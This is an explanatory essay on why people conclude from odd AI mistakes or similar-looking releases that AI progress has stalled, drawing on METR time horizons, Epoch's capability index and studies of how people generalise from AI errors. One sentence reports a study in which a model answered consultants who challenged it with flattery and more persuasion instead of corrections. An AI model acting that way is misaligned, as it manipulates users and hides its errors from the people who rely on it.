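# Why people conclude from a few mistakes or similar-looking releases that AI progress has stalled

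## The two inferences, and what "stalled" can mean

Claims that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has stalled often rest on a mistake an AI system made or on a new version that seemed no better than the last. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described both inferences in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. In the first, people see that AI can write programs and design websites but still makes mistakes, and they conclude that it will never do such work as well as a person. In the second, people talk to two consecutive releases, notice hardly any difference, and conclude that progress is over.

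Schrittwieser, who worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero at DeepMind before he joined Anthropic, thought both conclusions were wrong. Anthropic sells AI models, so he has a stake in the answer. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, he compared the situation to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when politicians and journalists kept treating the danger as remote although the growth in cases already made its scale predictable. He also extended the trends in two sets of measurements into 2026 and 2027. One set came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the other from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which had graders compare AI work with human work across 44 occupations without telling them which was which.

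AI systems still make mistakes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that grounding answers in documents has raised accuracy, but not to 100%. It also describes a Harvard study in which consultants who challenged a model's answers got flattery and more persuasion instead of corrections. New releases also often disappoint. In August 2025, Newport wrote in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that OpenAI's long-awaited GPT-5 seemed "just fine". In November 2026, the newsletter thezvi reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that feedback on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative because the model, though it could solve extremely hard problems, had trouble working out what its user wanted.

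### Models, releases, benchmarks and the frontier

A model is the program that produces the answers in a product such as ChatGPT. Its developer trains it, which means using text and other data to adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs are useful. A release is a version that the developer offers under its own name or number, such as GPT-5.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so researchers can give two models the same test months apart. The frontier is the best performance that any AI model has reached by a given date. Many releases don't advance the frontier, because companies also release smaller and cheaper models, and a competitor's model may already perform better.

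### Level, rate and ceiling

Someone who says AI has stalled may mean that its capability is low, that it is improving more slowly than before, or that it has reached a limit it will not pass. The table gives invented scores for three systems, as percentages of tasks solved on one benchmark.

| System | 18 months ago | 12 months ago | 6 months ago | Today | A year from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
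| A: low level, steady rate | 6 | 14 | 22 | 30 | 46 |
| B: low level, rate near zero | 12 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 44 |
| C: low level, ceiling reached | 12 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A, B and C all score 30% on a test today. Only their earlier scores distinguish A, which gains 8 points every six months, from B and C, which have stopped improving. "Stall" here means that the rate of improvement has fallen to about zero, as it has for B and C. A "slowdown" is a fall to a lower rate that is still positive. For example, if B had scored 6%, 18%, 26% and then 30%, its gains would have slowed from 12 points to 4.

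B and C have the same record up to today and differ only in the last column, which nobody can see yet. A person who claims a ceiling therefore needs another argument, such as an explanation of why the method cannot go further.

In the first inference Schrittwieser describes, people see a system get something wrong and conclude that it always will. In the second, they compare two releases and conclude that progress has stopped, and often also that AI has reached a limit.

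Anyone who claims that AI has reached a ceiling also has to specify what the ceiling limits. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a long-running Stanford study of AI, according to which there are limits to scaling, the practice of making models larger and training them with more data and computing power. That claim is about one method. Other methods could continue to improve the most capable models even if scaling is limited, and some particular task could remain beyond AI's abilities even if it isn't.

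Low success rates and fast improvement also occur together in real data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the company's own estimates of how often its coding agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) complete real research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks. The agents still failed more often than they succeeded in October, so anyone collecting failures then would have found plenty, even though the success rate on the longer tasks had more than doubled since March.

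In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam drew a more sceptical lesson from OpenAI's internal data. He argued that the length of task the agents could handle with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts implied. Because he was comparing the growth rate with forecasts, his claim does not show that growth had stopped.

METR's results show a low level of capability in one kind of work and fast improvement in others. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, including one that asked models to design AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although some other capabilities were still growing exponentially.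 The lack of useful designs shows how capable the models were when tested, but the rate of improvement on this task will be unknown until somebody repeats the exercise with later models.

Some decisions about AI depend mainly on its current level of capability, while others also depend on its rate of progress. A firm choosing whether to hand over a task this month cares mostly about the level, and METR (2026) noted that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. A firm redesigning jobs for the next five years also needs to know the rate. Investors are paying for future capability, and the sums are large enough to affect people who never chose to invest in AI. Constantin reported that the chipmaker Nvidia alone drove over 15% of the gains in US stocks in 2025, while the Stanford study judged AI to be "not yet paying its way". Legislators write rules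 that take years to come into force, so a stall would give them more time and a speed-up would give them less. They are now working out audit requirements while the rate is in dispute. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described a METR report that estimated development at Anthropic to be very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, and also the complaint that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence.

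### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Estimating the rate of AI progress requires a measure that stays useful for longer than a single benchmark does. A benchmark can no longer show improvement once models score close to the maximum. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. It is a property of the test, unlike the ceiling on capability in the table above. A benchmark is just as uninformative when every model scores near zero.

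The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The technique comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded. It resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams.

Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them as follows:

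expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point, so the same gain in capability can raise scores by different amounts on two equally difficult benchmarks. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML (machine-learning problems on unusual data) and ARC-AGI (visual pattern puzzles). As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises 20 points on WeirdML, from 39% to 59%, and 47 points on ARC-AGI, from 25% to 72%.

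A statistical fit estimates all the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together from the scores, which is possible because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and publishes a 90% interval around each estimate. The fit does not use release dates, so any rise in ECI over time comes from the scores and not from an assumption that newer models are better.

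The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no upper limit. A score of 140 therefore means little by itself, but a change in the slope of the frontier over time indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch AI also warns that developers can inflate their scores by tuning models to well-known benchmarks, that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field, and that old values may shift a little when new data arrive.

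### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates.
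2. It runs each model several times on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives six runs; Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight for the original work.
3. For each model it fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A second reading at 80% gives a shorter, more demanding horizon.

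A model with a 50% horizon of one hour should be expected to fail some shorter tasks. On one plausible curve, a hypothetical model with that horizon would succeed on 88% of quarter-hour tasks, 73% of half-hour tasks and 27% of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 23 minutes.

The number describes the difficulty of the task, though it is easy to misread as the time for which an AI can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

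In the 2025 paper, the frontier horizon was around 110 minutes and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the long-term trend. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new figures generally fell within the old intervals. This is some reassurance about the method, though new estimates could easily fall within intervals that wide. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

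The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam mainly objects to people reading the horizon as a measure of real work, which is messier. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

Both measures face a further objection. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that a claim such as "AI is hitting the wall" needs a scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat, and that no such scale of AI capability exists. Epoch AI intends ECI to be one, at least in theory, so that a step from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a step from 140 to 150. There is direct evidence that steps in the time horizon are uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ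 little in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Lewis's objection weakens claims of a slowdown more than claims of a strict stall. Stretching or squeezing parts of the vertical axis can make a steady climb look like a slowing one, but a flat line stays flat. The objection applies again if "about zero" includes small gains, because someone must then decide how small a gain has to be to count.

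### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose someone wakes up and thinks there is a one in five chance that it rained overnight, which is odds of 1 to 4, then sees that the street is wet. If streets are wet after 95% of rainy nights and 5% of dry ones, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives 19 to 4, or a probability of about 83% that it rained.

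Now suppose that the street is out of sight and the only clue is a grey sky, which follows 90% of rainy nights and 60% of dry ones. The ratio is 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 4, and the probability rises only to about 27%, because grey skies are common after dry nights too. A clue is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other, so the wet street is diagnostic and the grey sky hardly is.

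Testing the first inference means comparing the chance of seeing a given mistake today if AI will never do the task well with the chance of seeing it if AI will do the task well some years from now. Testing the second means comparing the chance that two consecutive releases feel alike if frontier AI has stopped improving with the chance that they do if it is improving as fast as before.

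## How one odd mistake becomes a verdict on the whole system

People often judge one another's competence from a single mistake. If an accountant can't add two short numbers, a client probably won't trust them with a tax return. The inference usually works, because people who can do hard sums can nearly always do easy ones. AI systems follow this pattern less reliably. ChatGPT passed a business school's operations exam but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

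In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) studied what happens when people judge AI as they would judge a person. They call this habit "human projection", which means assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI.

### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux start from an "ability model" of how people judge each other. In this model, each person has one level of ability in a field such as mathematics, and each task has one level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Under the model's further assumptions, failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and solving a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one. Item response theory rests on similar assumptions.

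Projection comes in when someone uses this model on an AI without knowing which tasks are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that the person perceives as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the person relies entirely on human difficulty, and at 0 the person ignores it. Dreyfuss and Raux derive λ by assuming that the person has a rough impression of what is hard for the AI and combines it with a starting guess based on human difficulty:

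λ = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_H²)

Here σ_s² is the variance of the errors in the person's impression, and σ_H² is the variance of the gap the person expects between human and AI difficulty. If the first is three times the second, λ is 0.75. New users have very unreliable impressions, so they should rely heavily on human difficulty. This is why Dreyfuss and Raux do not commit to calling projection a bias. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid some false conclusions, but might also learn much more slowly.

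### An easy failure in numbers

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a person and an AI, each with an even chance of being "able", meaning good at the work as a whole.

| Observation | Probability if able | Probability if not able | Belief after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person fails an easy task | 0.02 | 0.30 | 94% "not able" |
| AI fails the same easy task | 0.20 | 0.25 | 56% "not able" |
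| Person fails a hard task | 0.40 | 0.80 | 67% "not able" |
| Person solves a hard task | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% "able" |
| AI solves the same hard task | 0.80 | 0.75 | 52% "able" |

For the person, the likelihood ratio of a failure on an easy task is 0.30 / 0.02 = 15. Even odds become 15 to 1, or a 94% chance that the person is incapable. For the AI, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25, which raises a 50% chance to only 56%. An observer who applies the first row to the AI will therefore be 94% sure that it is incapable, when the evidence supports only 56%.

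The difference arises because this imaginary AI fails easy tasks at a rate of 0.20 even when it is good at the work as a whole, while an able person almost never fails them. If the AI's failures more closely matched what people find difficult, so that an able AI failed only 2% of easy tasks and a poor one failed 30%, the same mistake would be as strong a sign of low ability in the AI as it is in the person.

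### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to school maths

To measure difficulty for people and AI separately, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics, from fourth grade to high school. They measured human difficulty as the share of adults who got a problem wrong, with about 41 adults answering each problem on average.

In August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 attempted a set of problems once each and answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. However, it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people, including those that almost everyone solved. How hard people found a problem explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

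ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems. The experiment is still useful because its subject is how people form beliefs. ChatGPT's error rate varied little with how hard the problems were for humans, which made it easy to detect when people assumed that the model would struggle with the same problems humans do. How hard a task is for humans is a better guide to AI performance in other fields, including the software tasks behind METR's time horizons.

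Next, Dreyfuss and Raux asked online participants to solve ten of the problems. Of these participants, 222 also estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had answered each problem correctly, and 911 estimated the same for ChatGPT. More accurate estimates earned more money. The researchers told the ChatGPT group nothing about human test-takers, and they never mentioned difficulty.

Participants expected ChatGPT to do better than people overall, but to struggle with the same problems people do. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. For each additional 10% of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their estimate for ChatGPT by about 3 percentage points and for a person by nearly 7. Because ChatGPT did about equally well at every level of difficulty, participants overestimated it on the easy problems and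 underestimated it on the hard ones.

The next part of the experiment tested the effect of a single result. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT (or a person) would solve one very hard problem, saw whether it (or the person) had solved a different problem, and then estimated again. The different problem came from the easiest or hardest tenth, and the answer was either right or wrong. After dropping people who failed a comprehension question, Dreyfuss and Raux had 809 participants judging ChatGPT and 231 judging a person.

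As the ability model predicts, participants lost more confidence after an easy failure than after a hard one, but the effect was modest. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that failing a typical easy problem lowered confidence in ChatGPT by about 5 points more than failing a typical hard one. For a person, the difference was about 11 points. In this experiment, human difficulty distorted beliefs about AI more when ChatGPT succeeded than when it failed. Solving a typical hard problem raised confidence in ChatGPT by about 13 points more than solving a typical easy one.

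Participants had no way to know that ChatGPT's errors were unrelated to how difficult people find a task. Their beliefs were inaccurate but reasonable given the information they had.

### All or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that more experience with an AI often won't correct a mistaken judgment based on a single result. Suppose a manager has one easy task and one hard task to assign to a person or an AI. The AI does better on the hard task and worse on the easy one, so the manager should split the work. But a manager who completely projects human ideas of difficulty onto the AI will treat its good results on the hard task as proof of high general ability, and give it the easy task too. In their model, splitting the work is never a stable outcome for such a manager, who ends up using AI for everything or for nothing.

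The test began with 60 practice rounds. In each round, a participant chose either a person or an AI to answer a maths problem, then saw whether the answer was right. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of each type. Participants then decided who should answer ten more problems of each type.

Fifty-nine participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 saw a "black box" with the same success rate but no human features. More participants chose the AI for everything with Morgan (34%) than with the black box (15%), and fewer made the best choice, which was to use people for the easier problems and the AI for the harder ones (55% versus 73%).

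These are small groups. In an earlier sample of 309 people, people were also less likely to choose the AI for everything under the black-box description, but they were not more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in the earlier sample misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the smaller sample. The drop in overuse appeared in both samples, so it is better supported than the increase in good decisions.

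The experiment tested only overuse, because Dreyfuss and Raux chose success rates that would encourage it. Its results support the idea that people form one opinion of an AI and apply it to every task. The experiment does not show how often a bad first impression leads people to give up on AI altogether.

### Odd answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux studied bad impressions in a more realistic setting, using Dewey, a chatbot on the pregnancy and parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to prepared answers that people have checked. When it makes a mistake, it usually gives sound advice on a different subject.

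Some of the mismatches are much stranger than others. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install it, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily give the first one after mishearing the question.

The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges like this. In each pair, users had asked the same question in different words and received answers that parents rated equally useless. Other parents estimated the chance that a reasonable person would misunderstand the question as Dewey had, and their estimates differed greatly between the two answers.

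In the main experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents each read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable misunderstandings for 451 of them and unreasonable ones for the other 454. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles.

Among participants who saw reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the link to the chatbot, Dewey, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones. The unreasonable mistakes also reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. In the three weeks after the experiment, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey. Those percentages represent about 15 and 6 people, so the result for actual use is much less certain than the result for choosing the link.

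Dreyfuss and Raux think the stronger reaction is unwarranted, because users rate most of Dewey's answers as highly useful despite its strange mistakes. This is good evidence that participants could have been too harsh on Dewey, but weaker evidence that strange mistakes are uninformative in general. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food might have a worse matching system than one that only confuses two questions about car seats. To find out, researchers would have to check across many chatbots whether those that make the strangest mistakes also make the most.

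### Most mistakes do not spread far

People don't judge a whole AI system by every error it makes. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured when an AI's answer to one question changes people's beliefs about whether it will answer another correctly. They call the relationship between the first answer and those beliefs the human generalization function.

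Researchers collected 18,972 examples. In each, a survey participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw a model's answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects including law, literature and logic.

When Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random in a pilot, most pairs did not change people's estimates. Seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy, for example, gives people little reason to revise their view of its arithmetic. So they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and then used more of those pairs. The full set of examples therefore contains far more changes of mind than a random set would.

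People revised their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For randomly paired questions, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Both percentages may be too high, because BERT was trained on examples with many revisions, but the gap between them matches a pattern in the survey data.

The kind of question mattered too. BERT predicted that people who see a model get a basic question about colour right are unlikely to change their minds about whether it can answer a complex chemistry question, but are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong. This fits the ability model, in which anyone who can do the chemistry should certainly know the colours. Dreyfuss and Raux similarly explain that people generalize from maths to physics but not to literature because they expect the same people to be good at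 maths and physics.

People are most likely to judge a whole AI system by one odd mistake when the failed task looks like a basic skill that everything else depends on, such as counting letters or adding small numbers. Knowing the details of an obscure medieval treaty does not look like such a skill, so most people would not conclude from an error about the treaty that the AI cannot write a program.

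### From one AI system to another

A mistake by one AI system can also damage the reputation of another. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 people and found that participants generalized more broadly from AI failures than from human ones. The researchers call this effect algorithmic transference.

In one study, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas who lost much of her home care after her benefits were recalculated. Half read that an algorithm had done this, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

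The gap was also about half a point in a sample of 300 people chosen to match the US population and in a sample of 202 people with a background in technology. The effect is real but far from universal. In a random pair with one person from each half of the study, the person who read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to how similar people think AI systems are. Psychologists have long found that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, and people seem to see algorithms the same way. In a study of 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7, and that of human officials at 4.46. Statistically, this difference accounted for most of people's tendency to generalize more from algorithms than from officials. Greater knowledge of AI, measured by a 16-question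 test, did not reduce the effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people that the systems had little in common.

People had little reason to believe that government software systems were similar, because agencies buy them from different companies or build their own. Chatbots probably have more in common, since their developers use similar training methods. If so, people are right to generalize to some extent from one chatbot's mistake to another chatbot.

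Transference could also affect how people judge new releases. Someone who saw a 2023 chatbot invent a legal case may expect the same of a 2026 model because both are "AI". This is a guess, since Longoni and colleagues compared systems in different places, not successive versions of the same system.

### Experiments from 2026

Later experiments complicate the idea that mistakes on easy tasks do special damage. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with an AI tool that draws diagrams. Each of 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were all on the simplest diagrams for some participants and all on the most complex for others.

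Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. The bidding rules made it best to offer exactly what they thought a chance was worth. As expected, people who had seen more failures bid less: 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. But it mattered little whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams. The average bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

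The study does not rule out a small effect. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, participants reacted somewhat more negatively to easy failures. But the researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of about 5 cents in the bids, and an effect that large now looks unlikely in this setting.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unusual pattern of errors if it is clear. Their participants saw ten attempts in order of difficulty, or the reverse, and then a summary of the results. Someone who watched the tool fail the simple diagrams and draw the complex ones could learn what it was good at. People who see a screenshot of one ridiculous answer on social media don't see the tool's other attempts. The maths experiment was closer to this situation, because its participants also saw a single answer.

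Some evidence also suggests that people change their minds too slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI, with a fixed accuracy on each task, for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. People's estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction as they saw results, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

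Suppose someone thinks an AI is 80% accurate, and is as confident in that estimate as if they had seen it succeed in eight of ten attempts. If the next attempt fails, the record becomes eight out of eleven, so Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to about 73%. A person who updates half as much ends up at about 76%.

The same participants carried their opinions from one task to the next. When someone's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher, even though the tasks were unrelated. Biswas and colleagues also describe work by Richardson and colleagues in which a poorly performing algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

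People may, on average, change their opinion of a system too little after ordinary errors and too much after an error that no competent person would make. Neither experiment settles this, because both used controlled errors instead of the strange answers that spread online. They also used artificial tools, so they provide little evidence about whether people in 2026, after several years of using chatbots, still judge what is hard for a chatbot by what is hard for a person. Vafa and colleagues expected that people might generalize differently as they came to understand language models better.

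### Projection also makes AI look better than it is

People who dismiss an AI after it fails an easy task can, by the same reasoning, overrate it after it solves a hard one. In the invented example above, solving a hard task raises the probability that a person is able from 50% to 75%. For the AI, whose success rate does not depend on how hard humans find the task, the probability should rise only to 52%. A user who trusts an AI with a shopping budget because it solved an olympiad problem is making the accountant inference in reverse.

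Vafa and colleagues give several examples involving Llama-2, a model from Meta. It answered a question about saving and spending correctly, which raised people's confidence in its arithmetic, and then got a simple sum wrong. It also tracked the positions of players in one puzzle about a football team but failed on a nearly identical one.

Vafa and colleagues also calculated how badly such expectations could mislead people. They scored eight models by how well people's beliefs, as estimated by BERT, matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as might suit medical advice. They conclude that people can become overconfident about the largest models because a few good answers lead them to expect more good answers than they will get.

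Large and small models scored almost the same in the high-stakes case, with 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model, which was much smaller. At that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. A score near 0.38 implies that people would give those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. That was true of all eight models, so the calculation is stronger evidence of general overconfidence than of a problem specific to large models.

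Researchers can make the same mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses scientists who use language models to simulate people in experiments and may expect a model that does well on one task to do well on related ones. The paper cites work by Mancoridis and colleagues on "potemkin understanding", in which a model defines a concept correctly but cannot recognise examples of it. A person who can define a metaphor can normally spot one.

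People also overestimate how fast they will finish simple tasks with AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that they would finish easy tasks in about 43 seconds with AI, but they took 86. Their predictions for working alone were nearly right. Overestimating speed is a different error from misjudging accuracy, and human projection may not be the cause, but participants still overrated AI on tasks that people find easy.

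Overestimating an AI's abilities can do practical harm. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 made consultants less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that a more capable AI can lower the combined output of people and AI if workers overrate it and put in too little effort themselves. When workers underrate the AI, improvements to it still help, but by less than they could.

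### From a low opinion to "it never will"

These studies measured how good people thought an AI was, whether they would use it, or whether they expected another system to fail. The results can explain why a strange mistake makes people underestimate what an AI can currently do. None of the studies measured beliefs about progress over time, so they did not test why someone would go further and conclude that AI will never do the task well.

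The ability model may encourage that inference, because it treats ability as a stable trait. That is reasonable for people over short periods. An accountant who can't add today probably won't be a good accountant next spring. But a company can replace the AI model behind its product with a better one in that time. People who think of "the AI" as a single individual with a fixed ability may not allow for this. Researchers could test the idea by showing people an AI model's mistake and asking them to predict how well a model released two years later would perform.

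Dreyfuss and Raux show how a low opinion of AI could survive real improvement. In their model, a manager who never uses AI sees no new evidence about it, so any pessimistic opinion can last indefinitely. As the technology improves, a manager who assumes that the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI starts using it later than one who judges each task correctly. When the AI finally does well enough to change that manager's mind, the manager hands over every task, including those that people still do better.

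## What a failure can and cannot show about the trend

Most people learn about AI's best-known mistakes from other people. Someone asks a chatbot a simple question, gets a ridiculous answer and posts a screenshot, while the users who got a sensible answer that day have nothing to post. The mistakes that reach the public are therefore a selected sample, and their number depends on more than the error rate:

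mistakes people see = users × questions per user × error rate × share of mistakes that spread

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Suppose each user asked ten questions a week, and the error rate fell from 10% to 1% over those years. ChatGPT would have given 100 million wrong answers a week in 2023 and 120 million in 2026, even though each answer was a tenth as likely to be wrong. The weekly number of mistakes would have fallen only if the error rate had dropped more than twelvefold.

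The error rates and the ten questions are invented, and how much each person uses AI has probably changed. If people now ask more questions, or harder ones, there will be even more mistakes.

Suppose that one wrong answer in a million spreads widely. That makes 120 popular screenshots a week in 2026, compared with 1,200 if the error rate had stayed at 10%. Someone who sees three or four of them a week can't tell whether the error rate has fallen, because they would almost certainly see a few either way. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so seeing a ridiculous answer on social media is little evidence for or against progress.

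People also remember some examples more easily than others. In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Words that begin with R are easier to think of than words with R in third place. An absurd answer from a chatbot is also easier to recall than ordinary correct ones, so people who rely on memory will probably overestimate how often chatbots fail.

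The same selection affects successes. Companies and enthusiasts share their most impressive results, and these are no better a measure of progress.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

A failure shows that one system got one question wrong on one date. The error rate across many attempts at similar questions measures the system's capability on that date. Measuring a trend requires giving the same test on at least two dates, with the same scoring and conditions, such as whether the model can use a calculator.

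In the most famous AI mistake of recent years, even the largest language models used to say that the letter r appears twice in "strawberry" instead of three times. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) points out that a person who has learned to count one letter can count any other, which helps explain why the mistake looked so damning.

The cause lies partly in how models receive text. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into chunks called tokens and replaces each one with a number. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers instead of letters. To count the r's, it must have learned from its training text how each token is spelled. Capital letters, spaces and punctuation change the tokens, and the paper lists variants of "strawberry"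 that together use 22 different ones.

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) gave several models the same letter-counting questions. GPT-3.5 got 79.1% right and the later GPT-4o got 89.5%, so the error rate halved.

In early 2026, *From Tokens To Agents* described the strawberry mistake as one models made "until recently". Rabe and colleagues agree that many models have improved on the original question, but report that small variations still cause errors. The original has also become a poor test, because so many web pages discuss it that a model could answer from memory. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) therefore tested six models on invented words as well as "raspberry". It reports that models often list the letters correctly in their working and then give the wrong total. An answer about "strawberry", whether right or wrong, is therefore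 weak evidence about whether progress has stalled.

What a failure shows also depends on which model was tested. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models usually answered "1" whatever the word was. These scores are little evidence about frontier models, but someone who tried one of these older models in 2026 might conclude that nothing had changed since the strawberry screenshots.

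Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem tokenization explains. Rabe and colleagues trained two small models on the same data in the same order, but gave one extra information about how its tokens are spelled. That model answered 27.4% of counting questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the other, which suggests that hidden spelling is a cause. However, Uzan and Pinter found that the number of tokens in a word had almost no relationship with whether models counted its letters correctly. The length of the word and the number of times the letter appeared mattered more. Both findings can be true. Tokens hide the spelling of nearly every word, so tokenization could cause many errors without determining which words are hardest.

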